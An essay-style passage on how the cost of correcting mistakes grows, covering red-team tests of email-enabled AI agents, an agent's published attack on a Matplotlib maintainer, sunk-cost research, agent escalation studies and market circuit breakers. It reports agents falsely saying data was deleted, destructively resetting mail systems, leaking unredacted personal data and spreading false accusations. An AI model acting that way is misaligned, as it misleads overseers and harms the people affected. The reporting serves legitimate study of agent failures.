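Sometimes the mistake is failing to delete data or giving it to the wrong people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, chat access, long-term memory and permission to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used the language model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The eleven case studies show that certain failures can happen, but not how often they do.

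In one case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the email, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed it and confirmed twice, Ash reset its entire local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail provider's server, where Ash's owner could see it, and the owner had to reinstall the mail system by hand.

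In another case, Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of them complained. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone. A second researcher then found that Ash still had the information, because the full conversation was part of the text the model was working from. Wu and colleagues found the same problem when restoring agents from checkpoints that covered only some of the agents' parts. Making an agent forget something requires knowing every place where the agent stores information.

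Leaks are harder to correct than failed deletions. Shapira and colleagues planted a US Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the emails of an agent's fictional owner. The agent refused when a researcher asked directly for the Social Security number, but sent the whole email unredacted when the researcher asked for that.

The owner of leaked information can't take it back but can sometimes make it useless by having it replaced. A bank will issue a new account number in a few days, and an owner who acts quickly can close the old account before someone misuses it. The US government rarely issues a new Social Security number, and a medical history can't be replaced.

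### Restoring a controller does not restore the world

Suppose the pump company has a robot arm that presses seals into pump housings. It picks up one of the wrong seals, presses too hard and cracks a housing. An engineer can restore the arm's controller to its state from a minute earlier, but the housing stays cracked.

The restore may even make things worse, because the controller's record now shows an intact housing and the arm may press a second seal into the broken one. A restored agent may similarly send its emails twice. The engineer instead has to update the record to match the actual state of the workshop. The engineer can then simply buy a replacement housing, and this kind of compensation is good enough for most damaged objects.

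Injuries are different, as a crash in San Francisco showed. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless taxi operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and followed the usual procedure of pulling over to get out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath the car.

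Pulling over is meant to make a crash scene safer, but here it added to the woman's injuries because the software misjudged where she was. A month later, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. The change applied only to future crashes and did not help the woman, whom Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million.

Medical care can limit the harm from an injury, but how much it helps depends on when it starts. The CRASH-2 trial tested tranexamic acid, a drug that slows bleeding, in about 20,000 injured patients. Among patients treated within an hour, 5.3% of those who got the drug bled to death, compared with 7.7% of those who got a placebo. Among patients treated after more than three hours, the figures were 4.4% and 3.1%, so late treatment appeared to do harm.

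Death is the extreme case of harm that cannot be repaired. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

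Neither money nor a quick response could undo any of the harm to those children. If outdated intelligence was the cause, correcting it quickly could at most have protected people at other wrongly chosen targets.

### Repairs that cause damage

The PocketOS agent caused the deletion while trying to repair its login problem. Abdelwahab observes that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and sometimes make things worse. People in a hurry can also make things worse, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working.

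Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But AI had been finding security flaws faster than before, and organisations were rushing to patch them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this patching, but that explanation covers only one of the outages.

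The damage from a faulty update can outlast the update itself. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected every computer that hadn't yet installed it. Many of the others crashed each time they started and couldn't download the corrected version, so technicians had to repair them by hand, which took several days at some companies.

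Testing a patch leaves the original flaw open for longer. If an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and a day of testing would cut that chance to 1%, the testing saves $10,000 on average. It is worthwhile if leaving the flaw open for another day costs less than that on average, but not if attackers are already using the flaw.

### Do people believe a correction?

Unlike lost data or physical harm, the harm from a false public statement is in what readers believe. A company can correct its website, but the harm remains until each reader who believed the statement changes their mind.

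People can keep relying on a false statement after reading a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read that careless storage of flammable materials caused a warehouse fire, and later read that this was wrong. Many still mention the flammable materials when asked why the fire spread so quickly. One explanation is that the correction removes the cause of the fire without supplying another, and people prefer a wrong explanation to none. Corrections work better when they provide another cause, such as arson.

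A false statement usually has only a small effect after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrected misinformation still had an average effect of r = −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and less well when people had heard the false claim several times or the correction came later.

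The evidence on false claims about a person is even more mixed. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 short, mostly dull statements about a man called John. One was that he had done something bad, and some participants read a later statement retracting it. Everyone then rated how likeable John was on a seven-point scale.

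| False claim about John | Drop in rating without a retraction | Drop that remained after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| He had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 (may be chance) |
| He kicked his dog in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| He cut down his neighbours' tree | 0.69 | None |

Only the claim about the dog had a clear lasting effect, and even then about four-fifths of the damage went away. Across all three experiments, Mickelberg and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out a lasting effect. The claim that did the most damage also had the largest remaining effect. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* offers a reason. In that study, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation equally, but negative misinformation had a stronger effect to begin with, so more of its effect remained.

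Correcting false scientific claims may be less effective. A meta-analysis of 75 studies by Chan and Albarracin found an average effect of d = 0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) have replied, so the question is still open.

### Who sees the correction?

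John's reputation recovered under nearly ideal conditions. The retraction was clear, it came a few minutes after the claim, and everyone in that group saw it. In public life, many people who read a false claim never see the correction. Let c be the share of the original readers who see it, and k the share of the damage that remains in those who do. The share of the total damage that remains is then

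1 − c(1 − k)

If k is 0.2, roughly the figure for the dog, and a quarter of the readers see the correction, 80% of the damage remains. Reaching more readers matters more than improving the wording, because a perfectly convincing correction would reduce the damage only to 75%, while showing the ordinary one to half the readers would reduce it to 60%.

Scientific papers show how hard it is to correct a false statement, even with excellent records. In 2008 the medical journal *Chest* retracted a 2005 trial of omega-3 supplements because of falsified data. Jodi Schneider and colleagues reported in 2020 that other papers were still citing the trial eleven years after the retraction. Of the 112 later citations whose wording they could check, 107 didn't mention the retraction, and 44 of those 107 described the trial in some detail. They also examined 152 citations of the papers that had cited the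 trial, and found 23 that may have passed on its claims.

The trial was typical. In 2021 Hsiao and Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited work after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. The writers didn't necessarily rely on the papers they cited, but few seem to have known about the retractions.

When a scientific paper is retracted, the later papers that relied on it mostly go uncorrected, even though citations publicly record which papers depend on which. No automatic process forces the later papers to change, and their authors have little reason to revisit them. Better records of which agents used which results would have the same problem unless someone had to act on them.

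### An agent's attack on a software volunteer

Agents can reach many readers before anyone has time to react. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher posed as the owner of the agent Ash and claimed that an invented man was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its contact list and to others outside it, and within minutes recipients were asking about it.

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that the agent was answering a request the project had labelled a good first issue. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and because he had written up this task for beginners to learn from. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing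 him of "gatekeeping", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. In a later post in the series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. These comments usually appeared where someone had linked to the agent's post but not to his reply or the original discussion. His estimate comes from comments he happened to read, but it fits the pattern in which corrections fail mainly because they don't reach people.

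He later wrote that the reply had worked "for now". He also thought he had been unusually well prepared, because he already knew an AI agent had written the post, understood how such agents worked and had a free day to answer it.

The news site Ars Technica then added to the damage when it covered the story on a Friday with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. It took the article down the same day and published a retraction that Sunday. The retraction, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), called the episode "a serious failure of our standards". But the removal created a new false impression, because some readers took it to mean that the story about the agent was false. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the original text and explain exactly what had been wrong with it.

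The agent posted the attack and then an apology within one 59-hour stretch of nearly continuous activity. A correction from the original source should carry extra weight, but the attack stayed online. The agent's anonymous operator let it run for six days after the attack before coming forward, and denied ordering or reading the post. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post.

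Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it went quiet. But he asked GitHub, the site that hosted its work, not to delete the agent's account. Deleting everything would have removed the evidence behind his reply without fully repairing the harm, because other people had already copied and discussed the accusations elsewhere.

### How the cost grows with time

The same delay can matter a great deal for one kind of damage and hardly at all for another.

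| Damage | After hours | After weeks | After years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Little change if a copy exists | More new records to merge, and copies begin to expire | The last copy has probably gone |
| Injury | Can decide whether the person lives | Can affect how well they recover | Little more to gain from speed |
| False statement | Many readers have already seen it | Others have repeated it | It can still gain new readers |

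The damage from lost data grows slowly while a backup exists, then jumps once the last one is gone. If PocketOS had heard from Railway a day later, the rental firms would have had another day of disruption and another day of bookings to merge. If Railway had deleted the last disaster backup in the meantime, the firms would have permanently lost three months of records.

Most of the harm from an injury is done within seconds, and the rest depends heavily on the next few hours. After that, the main reason to hurry is that the same fault may hurt someone else, as it could have with any of Cruise's 950 cars.

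A false statement has no comparable deadline. The harm it does tends to grow fastest at the start, when most people read it, and then more slowly as others repeat it. A reply on the first day can reach some readers along with the claim, but a year later the person it harmed would have to look for those readers one at a time.

These differences suggest an order of work for an employee who discovers all three kinds of damage on the same morning. The injured person and the machine come first, and the false statement needs a response that day. The database can usually wait until the afternoon, as long as somebody has already checked when the backups expire.

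## Why do people and organisations put off correction?

People don't always start correcting a mistake as soon as they notice it. An employee may want to make sure first, hope the problem will go away, or dread telling the manager who approved the system. This hesitation adds to the detection delay. In the growth model with b = 0.5, the cost rises from about $15,000 to $41,000 if an employee notices the wrong catalogue entry after two hours and then spends two more wondering what to do.

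Most research on this kind of hesitation is about projects where a manager has to approve each new round of spending. If the manager does nothing, the spending eventually stops. AI agents, however, keep ordering parts and sending emails until somebody stops them, so if the manager can't decide, the work continues as if they had approved it.

### Staw's investment experiment

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to imagine that they ran the finances of a company with falling profits. After reading ten years of sales and earnings figures, they gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. They then read the results for the next five years. Half the students saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other had declined further, and the rest saw the reverse. Finally, they divided another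 $20 million between the divisions. A second group made only this final decision, after reading that somebody else had made the first.

Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for putting more into a failing course because of what one has already put into it. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first funding choice gave their division 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly, but only 46.0% if it had done well. The tendency was weaker among students who had inherited the choice. Staw's explanation was that people who feel responsible for a bad decision try to prove it was right.

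Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more from the money. A student could reasonably have thought that the struggling division needed research more, so the experiment doesn't show that the students decided badly.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. In the mid-1980s, Singer and Singer put 96 people in the condition where Staw had found the strongest effect, and they gave the failing division only 46% of the money. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven versions about advertising and product design with 365 students, who on average reinvested 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's own scenario into Polish and also analysed 365 people. Their participants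 favoured the successful division, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, they did not ask the participants responsible for that choice to justify it briefly, which might have weakened the effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

A 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles was more favourable. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time, and that personal responsibility also increased escalation on average. But a meta-analysis can't fully correct for unpublished studies that found no effect, so the large failed replications still count against the effect of responsibility. That effect probably exists in some settings but is less dependable than Staw's figures suggest.

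### Ski trips, theatre tickets and a plane

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested the simpler idea that people keep going because they have already paid. In their best-known question, the president of an airline company must decide whether to build a plane that radar can't detect, when a competitor has just started selling one that is faster and cheaper to run.

| Decision | Number who said yes |
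|---|---|
| Spend the last $1 million on a $10 million project that is 90% complete | 41 of 48 |
| Spend $1 million on a new project | 10 of 60 |
| Spend $10 million on a new project | 10 of 60 |

The difference is large, but sunk costs may not explain all of it. The first group could get the result of a $10 million project for another $1 million, an option neither of the other groups had, so finishing was a better deal than starting, even if it was still a poor one.

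Another question avoids this problem. People imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one, then found that both were on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more and couldn't return either ticket. Even so, 33 of 61 chose the $100 trip. The price should have made no difference, because they had already paid for both.

Arkes and Blumer also tested real behaviour by randomly giving discounts to some people who bought season tickets at a university theatre. In the first half of the season, those who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. By the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because the larger discount had no more effect than the smaller one, and with only 54 people the difference reached the usual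 threshold for statistical significance only because the researchers had predicted its direction.

Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the lottery they had earned. People tend to overvalue things they own, whether or not they worked for them, but this tendency explained only about a third of the result.

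One explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. The first €6,000 of a loss hurts more than the next €6,000, so somebody who is already losing may risk a further loss for a chance to break even. Arkes and Blumer add that people don't want to look wasteful. Cancelling an order for the wrong seals means admitting the waste, whereas a manager who leaves the order alone can hope somebody will find a use for them. Taking economics courses didn't reduce the effect in their studies.

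### The nuclear plant that never opened

Experiments with students leave out much of what keeps a real project going. Staw and Jerry Ross sorted these pressures into four groups: the project's economics, the psychology of its managers, social pressure from people watching, and institutional pressure from rules, politics and the organisation itself. In 1993 they applied this scheme to the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966, expecting it to cost about $75 million. By the time the company agreed to abandon it in 1989, the cost had passed $5 billion and the plant had never gone into commercial operation.

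A power station earns nothing until it is finished, which gave the company a reason to put off abandoning the project. Late in construction, the remaining cost could look small compared with the value of a working plant, and after each overrun the company had a new remaining cost to compare with that value. Managers who had defended the plant for years also had psychological reasons to see each setback as temporary.

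Social pressure grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as local opposition to the Shoreham nuclear plant strengthened. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it couldn't evacuate residents safely in an emergency. Abandoning the plant then would have meant losing a public dispute as well as an investment.

The institutional pressure may have been the hardest to resist. A regulated electricity company can usually charge its customers for a plant that supplies them, but it may have to bear the cost of one it abandons. Abandoning the plant could therefore have ruined the company, even if finishing it was a waste for Long Island as a whole. The company gave up the plant only after New York State agreed to take it for $1 and let the company raise its prices. The $5 billion had already been spent, but the agreement changed who would pay for the failure, so the company could afford to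 stop.

Shoreham fits the argument in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that the convincing examples of sunk-cost bias come from organisations and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition. Some people even count on such pressures to keep a project going. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who wanted to start more plants before opponents noticed, because with enough concrete in the ground "no one in their right mind will stop us".

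### Who should decide to stop?

A newcomer may correct a bad decision sooner than the person who approved it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested this with nine years of data from 132 Californian banks. When a borrower stops repaying, the bank has to admit the loss by setting money aside for it and eventually writing off the loan. The study found that turnover among senior managers predicted both steps. Bad loans don't seem to have driven the managers out, because neither step predicted turnover.

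Timing alone can't prove that the new managers' distance from the loans made them more honest. A new chief executive also has a selfish reason to announce losses early, because the predecessor gets the blame and later results look better. The motive may not matter much for the bank's balance sheet, but a newcomer with this incentive could write off loans that were still worth collecting.

*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* provides stronger evidence that the change of leader causes the change in policy. It examined Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, regardless of the state of the banks' loans. Their successors set aside more money for future bad loans and reduced lending.

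Replacing the decision-maker doesn't always lead to correction. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested this directly in 2022, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, records their result as mixed. In the three experiments in *Vicarious entrapment*, people who took over a failing programme invested more in it if they felt connected to the person who had started it. Just imagining that person's point of view could create such a connection. A manager's deputy may therefore be a poor replacement, as may a newcomer who has spent a week hearing why the original decision made sense.

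Stopping agents requires distance from the original decision to use them. A company can't replace its chief executive after every mistaken order, but it can let someone outside the purchasing department stop the purchasing agents without asking the manager who introduced them. An automatic halt goes further and removes this decision from people altogether. The manager should still help with the repair, because an outsider who knows enough to switch off the agents may not know which suppliers will accept a cancellation.

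### When carrying on makes sense

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that people often have rational reasons to respond to past spending: what it reveals, its effect on reputation, and limits on money or time.

Past spending can show how close a project is to success. Suppose a company has tested eight of ten possible causes of a leaking pump without finding the fault. If exactly one of the ten is responsible and each was equally likely at the start, the next test has a 50% chance of finding it, compared with 10% for the first test, so what the company has learned gives it good reason to continue. But if nobody knows how many possible causes there are, eight failures might suggest that the company is looking in the wrong place.

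A reputation for finishing things also has value. A haulier may buy an extra truck for a customer that keeps its promises, but not for one that cancels whenever it gets a slightly better offer. This reason is less convincing when the reputation at stake is the manager's own. Armstrong and colleagues note that a manager whose career depends on avoiding visible failures may sensibly support a bad project until it recovers, even though this harms the company.

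A limited budget can make it impossible to start again. If the pump company has spent €6,000 of a €7,000 budget on the wrong seals, it can't buy another €6,000 worth, however useful they would be. It may have to adapt the seals it already has. The money already spent still earns nothing, but the company has only €1,000 left.

Exit costs, which arise only if a project stops, are another reason to continue. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) includes them among the factors that may decide whether people recommit to a project. People easily mistake exit costs for sunk costs, but only exit costs are part of reversal cost.

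Suppose the pump company spends €80,000 having agents convert its parts records for a new ordering system, then finds a better system that needs the records in their old format.

| | Finish the conversion | Switch systems |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the working system | €50,000 | €70,000 |
| Still to pay for it | €20,000 | €25,000 |
| Cancellation fee | None | €8,000 |
| Changing converted records back | None | €12,000 |
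| Gain from now on | €30,000 | €25,000 |

The €80,000 is a sunk cost, so it isn't in the table. The company should finish because switching would cost an extra €20,000 in fees and repairs. A manager who refused to switch because of the €80,000 would make the right decision only by accident. The same manager would also refuse if cancelling were free, when switching would gain €15,000 more than finishing.

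Taking two weeks to decide could also turn a project worth stopping into one worth finishing. If the agents' work adds €3,000 a week to the cost of changing the records back, that cost was only €6,000 two weeks ago. Switching would have gained €31,000 at that point, while finishing would have gained at most €30,000 because there was more left to convert.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if it brings useful information, but the agents don't have to keep running in the meantime. The employee who notices a possible catalogue error after two hours needs two more to check it. If the error is real, letting the agents continue during the check adds about $26,000 to the cost. If pausing them loses $2,000 of useful work, pausing is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real error is above about 8%, so it can be the right choice even when the employee is fairly sure that the catalogue is correct.

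### Do AI agents escalate?

A language model has no career to protect, but it is trained on text written by people who do. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave versions of Staw's task to o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Across 6,500 trials in four settings, the model acted as an investor, advised a human executive, discussed the decision with another copy of itself, or played an executive under heavy personal pressure.

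| Setting | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investor whose own choice had failed | 500 | Gave the failing division 23% of the money |
| Investor whose predecessor's choice had failed | 500 | Gave it 26% |
| Investor whose own choice had succeeded | 500 | Gave the successful division 72% |
| Investor whose predecessor's choice had succeeded | 500 | Gave it 71% |
| Adviser | 2,000 | Never backed a plan to reinvest in a failing division |
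| Senior agent with an assistant | 249 | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
| Two equal agents | 251 | Escalated in 99.2% |
| Executive under combined pressures | 2,000 | Gave the failing division 69% on average |

As an investor, the model did the opposite of Staw's students. It moved money away from the failing division, and slightly more when it had made the earlier choice itself. This looks rational, but the model may have recognised the famous experiment, since the scenario kept the experiment's original dates of 1967 and 1972.

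The adviser's results are harder to interpret. The model rejected all 500 plans to put more money into a failing division, but it also backed only 12.6% of plans to move money out of one. When the first investment had succeeded, it backed 85.8% of plans to move money away and 5.6% of plans to stay. An adviser that simply favoured the better-performing division would have done nearly the opposite in the last three of these cases, so the model's rejection of all 500 plans is weak evidence of good judgment.

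The result for two equal agents is the most worrying for collectives, because a second agent should be a chance to catch a mistake. The agents exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding, and they escalated in 249 of 251 trials. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share of money for consumer products is 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other. The groups are about equal in size, so the combined average should be around 0.73, but it is reported as 0.487. The two group figures are identical to the escalation rates, so somebody may have copied them into the wrong column. Barkett and colleagues also describe the study as evidence of rational behaviour in one part of their discussion and of near-universal escalation in another. Somebody should repeat the study before a company redesigns its agents because of it.

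In the last setting, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for more than twenty years. The executive owned stock options tied to that division, feared losing the job, was getting divorced and had a child's university fees to pay. In 97.45% of trials, the model gave the division at least 60% of a $50 million budget. The experiment had no version without these pressures, so Barkett and colleagues could only compare the result with an equal split. They can't tell which pressure mattered, or whether the model escalated because of past investment or because it was sensibly protecting its character's stock options. Few companies would give a purchasing agent personal pressures like these, but a prompt that tells an agent it owns a project and is proud of it might have a milder effect.

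All four studies used hypothetical money and the same model, which is now old. Nobody seems to have repeated them with a newer one. Evidence from other models is mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Malberg and colleagues that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when expected value favoured stopping. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) included a task in which people stick with a goal long after a better one is available. It concluded that models seldom choose goals the way people do, so results from human experiments don't automatically apply to agents.

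Agents on long tasks often fail to correct themselves. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measured how often an agent's next step was wrong.

| Type of task | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Using a computer | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If each step depended only on the one before, these figures would imply that a run of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. The first mistake can outlast that run, because a later step can be correct in itself and still leave the mistake in place. The paper found that agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake, so it usually lasted until the end of the task. Some of the increase may also come from difficult parts of a task, where any agent would make several mistakes in a row.

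Agents may put off correction partly because of how they choose their next step. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents in predictable environments and found that those choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while those that looked ahead and compared where each option would lead recovered consistently. Looking ahead also helps with sunk costs, because the agent has to compare what each choice will require and achieve from now on.

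None of this shows that the agents were escalating in Staw's sense. His students knew that their division was failing when they gave it more money, while an agent that makes one wrong step after another may not have detected a problem. The two problems need different remedies. Starting a new conversation reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments, so handing the task to a fresh agent might help if the first one is defending its choice. It won't help if the new agent reads the same order confirmation and also assumes that the seals are the right size. The company would then need to check the order against the pump.

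## Do circuit breakers limit the damage?

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity automatically when some measurement crosses a limit, so it doesn't have to wait for a manager to admit that something has gone wrong. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades. The record shows that a halt can stop a fall in prices from feeding on itself, although it may also make investors rush to sell before trading stops. The idea is harder to apply to a company's purchasing agents because there is no single number to watch.

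### Four kinds of halt

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6% in one day. Exchanges, regulators and brokers have since added narrower ones.

| Halt | What starts it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All US share trading, for 15 minutes at 7% or 13% and for the rest of the day at 20% |
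| Price band for one share | The price is stuck at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds | Trading in that share, for five minutes |
| One exchange's own pause | A rule that the exchange sets | Trading on that exchange only |
| A broker's own limit | An order would exceed an amount set in advance, or looks like a mistake | That broker's orders |

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to set their own limits and block orders that exceed them before those orders reach an exchange. Knight Capital had set a limit but hadn't connected it to its orders.

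Trading can continue around a narrow halt. If one exchange pauses a share that a dozen others also trade, sellers can simply go elsewhere.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their findings that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

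The crash began in a futures contract called the E-Mini, whose price follows the S&P 500. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or protect themselves against a fall. They were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. When the same company had made a sale of this size before, it used human traders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

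High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon began selling too. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

By 2:45 there were so few other buyers that high-frequency traders were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. A program that measured only volume could not distinguish this trading from demand. The price dropped another 1.7%, and waiting orders to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

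At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the exchange pauses trading before a trade that would set off a chain of stop orders and move the price by more than six points, or about 0.6% at that day's low.

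Five seconds was enough for some sellers to hold back and for buyers to return. When trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied, and soon it began to rise. The fund's program was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the rest by 2:51, while the price was going up. The halt had broken the feedback between falling prices and disappearing buyers without stopping the program that set it off. (One crash can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.)

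### The crisis that the pause did not prevent

Individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini began to recover. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. These private circuit breakers made sense for each firm, but many tripped at about the same time, which removed buyers when sellers needed them.

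Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some thought the prices might be errors in their data. Others worried that exchanges would later cancel one half of a hedged trade, the same risk that firms faced after Goldman's options error in 2013. Cancellations were supposed to repair the damage, but the prospect of them gave firms a reason to stay away and let prices fall further.

In some shares, no real buyers remained. Exchanges required market makers to quote a price at all times, and firms that didn't want to trade met this rule with absurd offers, such as a penny to buy or $100,000 to sell. Programs instructed to trade at any available price accepted them.

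By 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, but the trades still stood. The pause had stopped the damage from growing but had not reversed any of it. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Someone who sold at 55% below the 2:40 price got nothing back. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many other trades at badly depressed prices stood.

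The market-wide breakers never tripped, because at the time they required at least a 10% fall in the Dow. The New York Stock Exchange did slow trading in some shares under its own rule, but people disagreed about whether this helped. Some said it sent orders to other exchanges with even fewer buyers, while others said it attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The CFTC and SEC had not settled the question when they published their preliminary findings.

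In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause, on all exchanges at once, for any large company's stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands replaced this rule in 2013, but they have caused problems of their own. On 24 August 2015 they triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other, but they can't do this reliably when trading in either keeps pausing.

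### Can a halt hasten the fall?

Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, and their selling may trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed how it can arise even if investors don't panic.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that optimistic investors think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $80. In normal trading the price is roughly the average of these values, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists own 90% of the wealth, the price is $98. The optimists have borrowed from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is safe only if they can sell quickly when prices fall.

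A halt takes away that option. An optimist who enters a halt with borrowed money could lose everything if bad news arrives before trading resumes, so the optimists must cut their holdings before the halt begins. Only the pessimists can buy those holdings, and they will pay only $80. The price when the halt begins therefore depends entirely on the pessimists' beliefs, even though they own just a tenth of the wealth. Optimists who expect this start selling as the price nears the limit, which pushes the price closer to it.

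The price falls further when there are fewer pessimists, because a market with more confident borrowers starts from a higher price. If each group owned half the wealth, the normal price would be $90 and the fall to $80 would be only $10, compared with $18 in the first case.

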